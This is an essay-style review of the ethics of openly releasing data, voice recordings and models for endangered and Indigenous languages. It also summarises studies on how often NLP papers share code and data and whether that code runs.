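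An open licence can also spread harm that began when the data was collected. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, an American non-profit, made this point with Aidan Pine in a June 2026 statement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*. They observe that large companies often publish models under open licences, as Meta did with speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada. If a company took the training data without proper consent, everyone who reuses the model adds to the harm. The licence makes reuse easy, and a software firm that sees it will probably assume that the speakers have already been asked for consent.

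Open release can remain a problem even when speakers take part in the research. *Plurification in/of language technology* praises community-based NLP in Africa, but points out that one well-known participatory project leaves its data open for everyone to exploit. It also reports a proposal by Fendji to put "sovereignty before openness" for African language data. According to Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, the Māori technologist Amber Craig expects companies that "don't care about us" to make money from Māori data and then sell it back to Māori as information about their own knowledge and ancestry. Craig's community at Papawai Marae is considering how to bring home data about its land and water and host it there.

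### Bad text in a small language

Machine-generated text does more damage to a language with little other text. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that volunteers on the Wikipedias of four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the magazine's own audit of the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences appeared to contain some machine translation.

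Wikimedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the committee's reasons. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation programs had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years, so the site had almost nobody to remove the nonsense.

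Alper and colleagues describe textbooks and dictionaries, apparently made with language models, that claim to teach Abenaki, Mohawk, Navajo or Ojibwe but are mostly incomprehensible in any language. Some name real language experts as their authors without asking them. A beginner who buys one cannot tell that it is wrong, and may spend months learning words that do not exist. Smaller errors matter too. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, mentions models that mistranslate traditional stories and leave out the ʻokina, a mark that represents a consonant in Hawaiian.

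These cases probably don't give a community a reason to withhold its texts. Google Translate, one of the tools behind the Greenlandic nonsense, is a service that Google runs without publishing the system. The fake textbooks seem to come from models that had seen too little of the real language. If speakers keep good text private, companies will probably still offer the language, but do it worse. The cases are a much better reason not to release a model until fluent speakers have checked its output.

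### Voices of the dead

With recorded voices, a good model may be more dangerous than a bad one. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) describes a synthetic voice in te reo Māori built from less than eight hours of recordings. When 68 fluent speakers listened to real and synthetic speech, they could tell which was which 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the listeners were relatives of the person whose voice it was.

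Thirty minutes of audio was enough for the Haida prototype. The longest of Bird's tours is more than 23 minutes and has a single guide, a senior man of the village, so a public release of the Kabulwarnamyo corpus might have come close to giving strangers the means to imitate him.

Because Lawrence had died, Alper and colleagues asked the immediate family, who gave oral permission to use the recordings for education. The team also tried to disguise Lawrence's voice by running about 50 of the recordings through a commercial voice changer and adding the results to the training data. The changer often garbled the consonants, turning *sg̱íw*, the Haida word for an edible seaweed, into *spíw*, which is not a word. Learners need a Haida voice mainly to hear those difficult consonants, so the disguise defeated the program's purpose. For now the team is not releasing the model publicly.

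People fear both fraud and insult. Cabin Radio's *Can AI be a tool for Indigenous language revitalization* reports a warning that somebody could make an Elder's synthetic voice say something nasty. The two organisations and Pine have heard the same concern from Indigenous communities, especially about members who have died, who cannot deny having said such things. Michael Running Wolf, who leads a project on speech recognition for Indigenous languages, says in WHEC's *How Indigenous engineers are using AI to preserve their culture* that the data differ from social media posts because they identify people culturally and the speakers may no longer be alive.

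Clear recordings of one person can be used to imitate their voice, which is a strong reason to withhold them from the public. This risk does not apply to a word list, a grammar or a spell-checker, so a community that refuses to release those needs another argument.

### The June 2026 statement

The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine wrote their statement mainly for communities that receive offers from technology companies. They think sellers exaggerate. For instance, a company may demonstrate its product in English, but as far as the three know, almost no AI technology can reach that quality in any Indigenous language. Money and attention then go to the product instead of the slower community work that keeps people speaking the language. They also raise environmental concerns, such as the electricity data centres use and the hydroelectric dams that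 can take Indigenous land.

Their advice to communities is to take their time, decide what they want a tool to do, publish terms of use, and protect online language data against scraping or restrict public access to some of it. For companies, they set these conditions:

- Community collaborators own the data and models entirely, and decide how anyone uses and distributes synthetic speech.
- The company does not release data or models openly without "clear consent from a community language authority".
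- Consent continues throughout the project, and the company asks again before it deploys or distributes a model, its training data or its speech.

The third condition partly solves the problem of unknown uses. A speaker who agrees to a recording in January does not have to foresee every model somebody might build, because the company must come back in June and describe the one it has built. The condition does not work for an open release, because strangers who download the model will not come back.

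The statement comes with ten questions for communities to ask companies. Several are about release: who weighs the benefits against the risks, whether qualified speakers test the model first, and what the company does when a community objects to something already published. Another is how the company handles material that may count as "public domain". This question is central to the disagreement because copyright law and a people's own rules can differ on how the same tape may be used.

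One question asks whether a company follows OCAP, FAIR and CARE, but it wrongly describes FAIR as an Indigenous data governance framework like the other two. This makes the question less useful than it looks, because a company could truthfully say that it follows FAIR without ever having spoken to the community.

Communities can enforce the statement only by withholding material, and it does not reject the technology. National Research Council Canada's *Speech generation for Indigenous language education* describes a project in which Pine has worked on speech synthesis for Kanyen'kéha (Mohawk), Plains Cree and SENĆOŦEN. The project aims to develop a procedure that other communities can repeat without outside experts or extra funding.

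### Who can speak for a community

Asking for the consent of a "community language authority" assumes there is one, but Kabulwarnamyo had several. Bird had approval from the traditional custodians, the board of the ranger organisation, the Northern Land Council and the university's ethics committee, and a senior elder, Dean Yibarbuk, approved the route. In a village of 50, an outsider who lives there for long periods can find out whom people trust. But these bodies were responsible for recordings made on that land and could hardly decide for all 2,000 speakers of Kunwinjku. A speaker in another town who wanted to publish stories would have no obvious reason to ask them.

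The Haida case is harder because it was unclear who could approve a release, and not releasing the model was a sensible response. Lawrence's family had a say because of the voice. So did Jordan Lachler, the linguist who compiled the recordings and runs the website, and the team was still contacting Lachler for permission when it described the prototype. Alper and colleagues also write that all the data and tools are ultimately for the Haida people, who have the right to decide what to share. Haida communities are in two countries. The team includes Haida-community scholars, but it acknowledges that it started the project itself, that standards for reusing archives this way are lacking, and that it needs more guidance from the community.

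An official language body is not always the right one to decide how a community's language data may be used. Greenland's language secretariat, for instance, sets spelling and approves new words, which doesn't obviously qualify it to decide whether a company may copy a speaker's voice.

Some communities are not free to set up an authority that could consent to releasing their data. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) discusses Manegacha, a language spoken in a few villages near the town of Rongwo. It argues that people who speak endangered languages typically have no access to political institutions, and that China severely restricts civil society. If a researcher must have an authority's consent, either nobody can release Manegacha recordings or the state decides, and the state may be what the speakers most need protection from. A researcher can still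 ask families one by one, and should probably keep the recordings closed, since publishing them could put people at risk.

People also disagree about who belongs to a language community. *The ethics of indigenous language revitalization*, a book chapter about language experts who live outside the community, treats decisions by "non-Indigenous language speakers" about spelling, teaching or digitisation as attempts at appropriation, and calls archiving "linguistic taxidermy". "Non-Indigenous language speakers" could mean people who are not Indigenous, which would exclude outside linguists, or people who do not speak an Indigenous language. The second reading would also exclude the grandchildren of speakers whom schools punished for using their languages, though these grandchildren may care most about getting the recordings back.

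Finally, an individual speaker may want to share what others would keep private. An elder might want to put a life story online so that relatives in distant cities can hear it, while the council prefers to keep all recordings closed. I think most people would agree that a council should not own an elder's memories, and a council with that power could use it to silence a critic. But the singer of a clan's song may not be the only one entitled to decide whether to share it. Alper and colleagues note that Haida culture has established values about who owns oral narratives and songs. Bird similarly asked guides to leave out secret knowledge.

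However, the elder's choice also affects the neighbours who refused. Once half an hour of clear speech is public, anyone can try to build software that speaks the language. The neighbours have protected their own voices and stories, but they can no longer keep the language out of software.

### What closed collections may lose

Outsiders cannot download a closed collection to check it. If Bird misheard a word ending, a linguist in another country could not notice the error. The usual substitute is a confidential independent check, which would work here if the community agreed to a visitor. A second linguist could walk the route with the recordings and ask the guides about the transcriptions. This might uncover more mistakes than checking downloaded files would, since the guides could explain what they had meant.

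Loss is a more serious danger. Most of the Alaskan Haida recordings date from the 1970s to the early 2000s and were made at home or in other casual settings. Alper and colleagues report that the tapes have deteriorated and that parts of them were accidentally recorded over. Better studio recordings exist, but they are privately held and unavailable to the public. If a collection has only one owner and one copy, a house fire can destroy it, or an heir who doesn't value it can let it be lost.

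A community can keep a tape safe without making it public by digitising it and storing copies in two or three places, with rules about who may listen. Small communities often lack the money for equipment, storage and someone to look after the copies, while a public website will store files for free. So researchers who accept a community's refusal to publish should also ask who will pay to keep the copies.

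### What refusal may cost speakers

Keeping everything closed can leave speakers without openly licensed tools like those Moshagen and colleagues describe for the Sámi languages. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), on a language model for Luganda, a major language of Uganda, presents openness as a form of self-determination. The developers trained the model from scratch on local texts so that speakers need not depend on foreign companies, and released it under an open licence to keep the language's resources accessible, editable and preserved. Luganda has millions of speakers, though, so people are unlikely to recognise an individual speaker in the training data.

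For smaller languages, withholding or delaying release mainly hurts learners. Sara Child, a Kwakiutl educator on Vancouver Island, told The Logic (2026) that decades of teaching had not produced speakers who "carry the soul of the language". Child mostly blames rigid schooling, which software will not fix, but the article suggests that new tools may help. A Haida learner far from the few remaining elders could practise with a synthetic voice every evening, but has to go without one while its release is negotiated.

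Negotiation takes years. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) supports community control of data, but acknowledges that setting it up requires much time and trust and slows the growth of datasets. For a language with fewer than ten fluent speakers, negotiation may take up hours that the elders would rather spend teaching.

Many tools do not require a public release. Learners can use the Haida voice through a site with a login, if the community wants one. Pine's project aims to publish a "recipe" for building a synthetic voice while each community keeps its own recordings and technology. *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (SFU News, 2026) describes a project led by Running Wolf that is developing AI-based lessons to help Indigenous communities train new speakers. According to WHEC, the project's difficulty is a shortage of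 Indigenous computer scientists. Opening more datasets would not by itself fix that shortage.

Openly released models can also help a community keep its own texts private. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026) presents models that split words into their parts and label what each part means, which linguists otherwise do slowly by hand. The developers published the models' weights because language communities often do not want to send their data to an outside company. A community can adapt the models on its own computer without showing its texts to anyone. However, the models were trained on annotated texts in many languages, and much of the test data is online. A community that keeps its texts private in this way still depends on other communities that allowed, or at least did not prevent, the use of theirs.

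## How often papers release their code and data, and whether it works

Since 2017, several groups of researchers have counted how often NLP papers release their code and data. Some only looked in the paper for a link or a promise to release them. Others followed the links, wrote to authors whose files were missing, or tried to run what they got. By 2021, a little over half of EMNLP papers linked to code, but in the few attempts to run such code, it often failed.

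### Links in papers from 2016

*A Quantitative Study of Data in the NLP community* (Mieskes, 2017) manually reviewed 1,758 papers from five 2016 conferences. Of these, 704 (40%) reported collecting new data or changing an existing dataset. About 65% of those papers linked to the data, but 18% of the links did not work, even though the papers were less than a year old. A reader could therefore reach the data for roughly 55% of the 704 papers. The published figures contain two inconsistencies, neither of which changes the overall result much. The text gives 468 papers with a link and calls this 58% of 704, when it is 66%, and it gives 18% for dead links where the results table has 15.7%.

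Most of the dead links led to personal pages at universities, which tend to disappear when a researcher moves or the university redesigns its website. Only about a fifth of the data was on a public hosting service such as GitHub. Researchers have since moved most of their files to such services, so this problem is probably less common now.

Mieskes did not open the datasets or write to the authors, so some working links may have led to incomplete data. About a third of the 704 papers used social media posts or other sensitive material, and only 3.5% of these, or about eight papers, reported anonymizing it. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but some papers printed usernames in their examples. A field could therefore raise its release rate by publishing data that it should have anonymized first.

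### Asking authors for what is missing

Wieling and colleagues searched all 395 full papers from the ACL's 2011 and 2016 meetings for links to code and data, then asked for whatever they couldn't find. In September 2017 they e-mailed the first author of each paper with missing files, and about six weeks later they sent all of its authors a reminder. They worded the e-mail to suggest that someone was about to reproduce the recipient's study. They admit this was not quite fair to the recipients, but people more readily say they would share their files than actually send them.

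| | Data, 2011 | Data, 2016 | Code, 2011 | Code, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that used any | 153 | 227 | 145 | 221 |
| Working link in the paper | 98 (64.1%) | 179 (78.9%) | 27 (18.6%) | 80 (36.2%) |
| No working link | 55 | 48 | 118 | 141 |
| Supplied on request | 18 (32.7%) | 17 (35.4%) | 21 (17.8%) | 51 (36.2%) |
| Available in the end | 116 (75.8%) | 196 (86.3%) | 48 (33.1%) | 131 (59.3%) |

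The percentages for requests are shares of the papers without a working link. Of the 221 papers from 2016 that used code, 80 (36.2%) had a working link. Authors sent a link for 50 of the other 141 and repaired one broken link, so requests succeeded for 51 of 141 papers, coincidentally also 36.2%. The data figures look better than the code figures partly because Wieling and colleagues counted datasets that anyone could buy.

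Authors supplied code half as often for the 2011 papers as for the 2016 papers. Researchers may have become more willing to share, but the older code had also had six years to go missing. Two sets of papers are too few to separate these explanations.

Code never arrived for 90 of the papers from 2016. For 42, the authors replied that they could not share it, for example because they had changed jobs, lost the files or used a company's private tools. For 32, nobody replied. For 12, the authors promised to send the code but did not, and for the other four, a broken link was never fixed.

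An ordinary reader would probably have had less success, because one of the people who signed the e-mails was a former president of the ACL. Wieling and colleagues also think their success rate is likely to be an upper bound. The experiment is nine years old, and more authors now put their code online without being asked, but it is still a good reason not to accept "available on request" as a substitute for a link.

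### What authors claim when they submit

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) used a much larger but self-reported sample: the reproducibility checklists for 10,405 submissions to four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors claimed to link to their code in 45.9% of all submissions and 47.5% of accepted ones.

The checklist answers probably overstate how many NLP submissions came with code. Magnusson and colleagues cite a study by Pineau and colleagues, in which authors said they had provided code for 38.8% of the 2019 submissions to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The figure fell to 27.7% when Pineau and colleagues counted only cases that at least one reviewer had checked. If NLP authors overstated to the same degree, the true rate would be about 33%. But many authors add a link only after acceptance, and the rate for the final versions of the NeurIPS 2019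 papers was 74.4%. Comments on the NLP checklist show that among authors who planned to release their code later, some answered "yes", some "no" and some "not applicable".

In 44.5% of the submissions, the authors had collected new data, and 28.9% of these submissions had no link for downloading it. Nearly one in eleven of the submissions with new data neither shared the data nor described how it was collected. The conferences accepted more than a quarter of those papers, even though reviewers had almost nothing to judge the data by.

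Submissions with new data had an acceptance rate about five percentage points lower than other submissions, even when they described how the data were collected. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that this is because new data are harder to reproduce and NLP researchers value models more than data collection. Whatever the reason, someone who spends two years recording a small language is at a slight disadvantage even before release is considered.

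Magnusson and colleagues recommend openness, but they did not publish the checklist responses they studied, because the checklist's creators had told authors that the answers were for authors and reviewers only. They offered the responses on request.

The newer Responsible NLP checklist can't update these figures, because it has no question about whether authors will release anything. It does give some idea of how carefully authors fill in forms. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the 3,214 public checklists from EMNLP 2025. In the main conference, authors gave 2,074 "no" answers that called for an explanation. They left 213 of the explanations empty and wrote ten words or fewer in another 721, about 45% in total.

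Word count is a crude test of carelessness, since an answer like "our data provider does not allow it" is short but clear. Contradictory answers are better evidence. In 15.5% of the main-conference checklists, authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to a question that depended on it. For instance, they might deny having used or created any artefacts and then confirm that they had documented them. (The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 6%.) Since authors were this careless with answers they knew would be public, the private answers from 2020 and 2021 should be read with at least as much caution.

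### Trends since 2016

*Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics: Is Source Code Enough?* (Arvan, Pina and Parde, 2022) collected the code links recorded in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of NLP papers, for five conferences from 2016 to early summer 2022. The share of papers with a link rose over the period. It was highest at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which had asked authors to think about reproducibility, and lower at LREC and COLING, which had not formally done so. At EMNLP 2021, 723 of just over 1,300 papers had a link.

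Arvan, Pina and Parde conclude that the conferences' encouragement worked. This is plausible but hard to establish from their comparison, because LREC papers often offer a dataset rather than a program. Evidence from machine learning makes it less convincing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Checklists did not start this trend, because the share was already rising by about four percentage points a year before NeurIPS introduced the first one in 2019. It rose by nearly six points a year afterwards. At ICLR, the rise stopped after the conference began inviting reproducibility statements in 2022, though the share there may already have been close to its maximum.

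Speech research has been less open. In *Investigating Reproducibility at Interspeech Conferences*, Arvan, Doğruöz and Parde (2023) compared 27,717 papers from seven conferences, mostly from 2017 to 2022. The share of papers with code at Interspeech, the leading speech conference, was nearly 40 percentage points lower than at NeurIPS, and only LREC had a lower share than Interspeech. They searched the Interspeech papers for any GitHub address, which can also pick up links to other people's programs. For the NLP conferences they used the Anthology's records, which miss some links. Both errors make Interspeech look more open relative to the NLP conferences, so the real gap is probably wider.

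This matters for endangered languages because many have little or no writing, so research on them has to start from speech. Arvan, Doğruöz and Parde accept that privacy sometimes prevents speech researchers from sharing, but think these researchers could share more than they do. Their count also covers code, which seldom contains anything private.

### From a link to usable files

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) report in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* that openness fell in 2025 at all five of the machine-learning and computer-vision conferences they studied. None of these is an NLP conference, though language models are now a large part of what machine-learning conferences publish. Their method was stricter than most, with a program downloading each repository (the online folder for a project's files) and a language model checking what was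 in it.

| | ICLR 2025 | ICML 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 3,827 | 3,339 |
| With a link that looks like the authors' own code | 3,272 | 2,734 |
| With a repository that downloads | 2,518 | 1,947 |
| With training or test code in it | 1,964 (51%) | 1,485 (44%) |
| With trained model weights | 837 (22%) | 532 (16%) |

Only 54% of the apparent code links in ICML papers led to code. Hicsonmez and colleagues attribute most of the failures to broken links. Other links led to other people's tools, which the language model had mistaken for the paper's own code, and some repositories contained only a short introductory file. Coakley and colleagues report a higher figure, 69%, for 2024, and much of the difference is probably because they judged openness from the text of the papers.

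The evidence for the reported fall in 2025 is mixed. At ICML the share of papers with code was about 44% in both 2024 and 2025, and at ICLR it fell by only about one percentage point. At NeurIPS the number of links that failed to download rose from 858 to 2,067. But that conference met in December 2025, and Hicsonmez and colleagues were collecting their citation counts by mid-January, so some authors may not have put their code online yet. Repeating the count a year later would show whether they did. The drop at ICCV, a vision conference, from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025 is stronger evidence of a fall.

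### Attempts to run the code

Wieling and colleagues chose ten papers for which they had both code and data, five from each year, and tried to reproduce the results. A master's student did the work on an ordinary laptop and spent at most eight hours on each paper. Six of the ten attempts succeeded, allowing for differences of up to two percentage points and a few minor gaps. Only one gave exactly the published results. That paper's authors had stored their code, data and commands together on CodaLab, a website for running experiments.

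Two of the five attempts succeeded for 2011 papers, and four of the five for 2016 papers. Combined with the availability figures, this suggests that a reader willing to ask for the code had a little under an even chance of repeating a 2016 paper. But five papers are far too few for a firm estimate, and one of the five was included because its authors had asked to take part.

One of the 2011 papers shows how much a result can depend on the version of a standard toolkit. The paper reported an accuracy of 94.98%, and the student got 94.8% with the same version of the toolkit but only 83.3% with the newest one. A reader who didn't know about the versions could easily have concluded that the paper was wrong.

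Arvan, Pina and Parde had less success with newer papers. They picked eight at random from the EMNLP 2021 papers with code, and got only two to work:

- Two releases had no instructions, and it was impossible to tell which part of the code produced which result.
- One needed a data file that was no longer online.
- One trained properly but relied for its scores on a program that nobody maintained any more.
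- Two crashed. One of them also required several graphics processors, which many universities could not spare.

Arvan, Pina and Parde contacted the authors about all six failed papers. Only two replied, and one supplied a fix, but it came too late to test.

Even the two successes met only a loose standard, since an attempt counted as successful if it produced any results at all. One system scored 5.81 when it should have scored 33.2. The other scored 87.72% against a published 90.52%, but to save time it was trained for one pass through the data instead of 200. Neither result is within the two points that Wieling and colleagues allowed. A link to code clearly does not guarantee that the code works, but the samples are too small and the tests too different to show that openness got worse between 2016 and 2021.

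*Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 149 NLP and machine-learning researchers. In the previous five years, 120 of them had tried to recreate someone else's work, and only 42% of those 120 usually got broadly the same results.

Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible AI papers rose from 28% to 64% between 2014 and 2024. They calculated this without running any code, by multiplying the share of papers that offered code and data by success rates from an earlier study. In that study, researchers reproduced six of seven papers with both code and data, and five of fifteen with data alone. The estimate for tens of thousands of papers therefore depends on 22 attempts, and it assumes that code from 2014 and code from 2024 are equally likely to work. There is solid evidence that sharing increased, but not that 64%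 of papers are reproducible.

Some papers can be reimplemented without the original code. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an experiment by Edward Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5% of them. With help from the original authors, the rate rose to 85%. This counts against the strict form of Pedersen's argument, that readers always need the software. But reimplementing the papers took a skilled programmer an enormous amount of work, and few readers would do the same for even one paper.

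### AI agents as testers

AI agents now do some of this work, which makes it possible to test many more papers. *RECLAIM* (2026) reports how often agents could reproduce machine-learning papers, depending on what the authors had released. The best overall was DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What the authors released | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
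| No code | 12% |

Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, succeeded on 15% of the papers without code. The table supports releasing everything, especially weights, which only 16% of the ICML 2025 papers provided. It also suggests that a complete release is often not enough, because the agents failed on most papers even when everything was available. Some of those failures were due to the agents' own limitations. The best agent got at least part of the result in 67% of its runs on papers without weights, and stronger agents would presumably do better.

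Agents have done much better in social science, where the analyses are usually smaller. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave two agents the code and data of published papers, and Claude Code fully reproduced 78% of them. The main difficulty was getting old software to run, rather than understanding the analysis. Several of the faults that stopped Arvan, Pina and Parde are of this kind, such as syntax errors and an abandoned scoring program, and an agent might now repair them in minutes. No agent can recover a deleted data file, so authors should worry more about losing data than about untidy code.

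### Papers that depend on a company's model

An experiment that used a model running only on a company's computers can be impossible to repeat, even if the researchers release everything they have. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, extracted the models used in 74,029 ACL Anthology papers published from 2018 to June 2026. Nearly half of the papers published since 2023 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

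Dong and colleagues found that, among papers with a closed model, 71.6% used at least one version that the company had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% used at least one that it had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model from the three companies was no longer available. Authors gave an exact version in only 14% of their mentions of closed models. A name such as "ChatGPT" covers several models that behaved differently, so readers often can't tell which one the authors tested.

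These figures measure how many papers depend on such models, not how much of their work can no longer be reproduced. A paper counts towards the 34.3% even if it compared ten systems and only one has been lost. However, according to Dong and colleagues, another group examined 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models and could not fully reproduce any of them.

The loss may be worse for small languages, where a paper's main finding is often how well a current model handles the language. If the model is no longer available, a speaker who doubts the reported translations cannot check them unless the authors published the model's output. Publishing the output takes almost no effort and usually raises no question of who owns the model. Models with public weights avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy, and 53.6% of papers since 2023 used at least one.

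### Citations and acceptance

Papers that release code tend to get more citations. Wieling and colleagues found that the 2016 papers with a link to code had 27 citations on average, compared with 15 for those without. When the most cited papers were left out, the averages were 14.3 and 7.3, so a few famous papers do not explain the difference. Hicsonmez and colleagues found a similar ratio at the machine-learning and vision conferences for 2021 to 2025, where papers with code averaged more than twice as many citations.

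Neither comparison shows that releasing code causes citations. Careful authors may write better papers and also be more likely to release their code. Some topics also attract more citations, and researchers working on them share code more often. Separating these effects would require comparing papers of similar quality, on similar topics and by similar authors, that differ only in whether the code is public.

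There is less evidence that peer review rewards releasing code. In the data from Magnusson and colleagues, reviewers rated submissions with a code link 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, the largest difference for any checklist item. But the conferences accepted papers with and without a link at nearly the same rate, so an author who only wants to get a paper accepted has little reason to spend time preparing the code.

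### Releases by language

Ranathunga and colleagues were the only group that both counted releases and sorted papers by how well resourced their languages were. They used the six classes described earlier, from class 0, with almost no data, to class 5, which includes English and Spanish. They took 20 papers from 2015 to 2023 for each class at each of three kinds of venue, except for one combination that had only 15, for a total of 355 papers.

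They then looked at the papers that introduced something new. At the main ACL conferences and journals, 44% of these papers did not mention whether it would be released, compared with 33% at LREC and 67% at other venues, mostly workshops, competitions and regional conferences. LREC did best, as one would expect of a conference about language resources, but 36% of its papers that promised to release data gave no address for it. With at most 120 papers for each kind of venue, any of these percentages could easily be off by nine points or more.

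None of these rates applies to NLP as a whole, because the sample, unlike the field, has equal numbers of papers on class 0 and class 5 languages. To illustrate with invented numbers, if authors released data for 70% of papers on class 5 languages and 40% of papers on class 0 languages, a sample with equal numbers of each would give 55%. But if the field published 19 papers on class 5 languages for every one on class 0, its overall rate would be 68.5%. Estimating the field's real rate would require weighting each class's rate by its share of all papers.

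The search method adds another distortion. Ranathunga and colleagues found papers by searching titles and abstracts for language names, but papers on English often don't name the language. They also point out that much research on small languages appears outside the ACL Anthology, for example in regional journals. A balanced sample is still the right choice for comparing classes, because a random sample of 355 NLP papers would contain very few on class 0 languages.

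For a second count, they followed every link in 430 papers from 2020 to 2023 whose authors had promised a release. This time they included all the suitable papers they could find for the two lowest classes (59 for class 0 and 71 for class 1) and 75 for each of the other classes. They recorded a dead end if a paper had no link, the link did not work, or the promised item was not there.

Many datasets could not be accessed, especially those for low-resource languages. Code was accessible more often overall, although class 0 languages again had a noticeable number of failures. Some tools were also no longer maintained, which matters most to speakers who do not program.

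For this count, Ranathunga and colleagues clicked each link only once, so they would have treated a promised release as missing if its website was down that day. They may also have missed broken or incomplete releases, because they accepted any repository that contained the right kind of files without running the code or checking that all the promised data were present.

Of the 25 morphological analysers (programs that split words into their meaningful parts) in this sample, 19 were for languages in classes 0 and 1. Developers build spell-checkers on these programs, so researchers who promised a release for the smallest languages were quite often working on something that speakers could eventually use.

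The differences between languages are much larger on Hugging Face. Ranathunga and colleagues counted the datasets and language models listed there for each language and took the median for each class:

| Class | Median datasets | Median language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 53 | 171.5 |
| 3 | 147.5 | 443.5 |
| 4 | 246 | 881 |
| 5 | 657 | 2,601 |

At least half of the 6,135 languages in class 0 had no dataset. Part of this pattern is circular, because the version of the classes that Ranathunga and colleagues used already takes Hugging Face datasets into account, so a language with hundreds of datasets there could hardly have ended up in class 0. The counts also ignore the size of each dataset, but the gap is so wide that better counting would not close it.

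It also has little to do with broken promises. If every author in the second sample had released what they promised, class 0 would have gained at most a few dozen releases for more than 6,000 languages. For most of these languages, nobody has made a dataset, or whoever made one has never published a paper about it.

### Missing information about communities

None of these groups recorded whether a language community received anything, or whether authors had kept something private at a community's request. Bird's recordings of guided tours, which stay in one village by agreement, would be counted the same way as recordings that a student lost. A spell-checker that researchers installed in a local school but never put online would count as a failure, while a collection of stories published without asking the storytellers would count as a success.

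A dead link is similarly ambiguous. Most dead links are probably the result of neglect, but a link also stops working when a researcher takes down a corpus because its speakers have withdrawn their consent. The higher number of dead links for low-resource languages might include some of these cases, which Ranathunga and colleagues had no way to identify.

Communities' refusals can explain very little of the missing code and data across the main conferences. In Schwartz's search of 9,602 abstracts, only 13 named an Indigenous language of North America, South America or Australia. Even if communities had refused the release of all code and data from those 13 papers, the overall rates would hardly have changed. But among papers on class 0 languages, a few refusals could change the rates considerably.

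The closest evidence on communities is about how researchers collect data. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of published research, found that communities rarely take part in data collection and that most datasets do not properly account for matters such as speakers' consent or gender balance. Many of the datasets had no licence or were for academic use only. This suggests that communities chose to withhold few of the missing datasets, since most communities were never in a position to decide. The inference is tentative because the review covers only speech recognition for African languages.

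With fairly little extra work, future counts could record whether authors mention a community's decision about release and whether they report giving the community a copy. The public EMNLP checklists could be a starting point. Jinnath and Zhao sorted the explanations for "no" answers by length, and someone could read the same 2,074 explanations for their reasons. Some refusals would not appear there, but authors might mention others under licences or consent.

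## What speakers and researchers say when asked

Several research groups have asked speakers, or the people who build technology for their languages, about sharing, ownership, credit or benefit. Most of the speakers who answered favoured sharing language data, often on condition that the community takes part or gets something back, and few refused outright. But the researchers mostly reached people who were online and already interested in language technology, and they asked such different questions that similar answers can mean different things.

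### Indigenous activists and teachers in the Americas

Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, surveyed 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from twelve Indigenous peoples, including the Maya, Mixe, Nahua and Quechua. They found participants by writing to language projects and public accounts, asking people they already knew, and putting out an open call on social media. All but one answered the survey's twelve questions in Spanish. Mager and colleagues also spoke at greater length with a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist.

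Seventeen of the 22 respondents said that their community had no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders. One wrote that "no one has the right to restrict the spread of the language". Other communities do have restrictions, so Mager and colleagues warn researchers not to assume that every Indigenous group will welcome work on its language. The question was also general, and someone who is happy to teach a visitor a few phrases might still object to making family stories available for public download.

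Opinions on who should own the data were more divided. The community got 29.4% of the answers, the speakers who took part 20.6%, and the outside research group 17%, which surprised Mager and colleagues. These percentages match whole numbers of answers if the total is 34 (ten for the community, seven for the speakers and six for the researchers), but not if it is 22, the number of respondents, so respondents could probably choose more than one owner. If so, fewer than half of them named the community, although community ownership is the first principle of OCAP.

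Mager and colleagues report a strong feeling that data should be publicly available. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the general feeling as being that data should be accessible to the community that speaks the language, which would not require making it public. One respondent distrusted academic institutions because academics and libraries held recordings that the respondent's people could not access. Either public access or a copy for the community would solve that problem. Another respondent accepted publication, but "always with the endorsement and consent of the community".

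Mager and colleagues also asked about publishing an experimental translation system, which is closer to a decision researchers face. The 22 respondents split almost evenly, with what must have been 12 in favour and 10 against (the paper's figures, 54.8% and 45.5%, add up to slightly more than 100%). Opponents feared that learners would pick up mistakes and that the system would garble cultural concepts. Supporters thought people could correct a poor system over time. So even people who like the idea of machine translation, as most of these respondents did, may not want researchers to publish a poor system.

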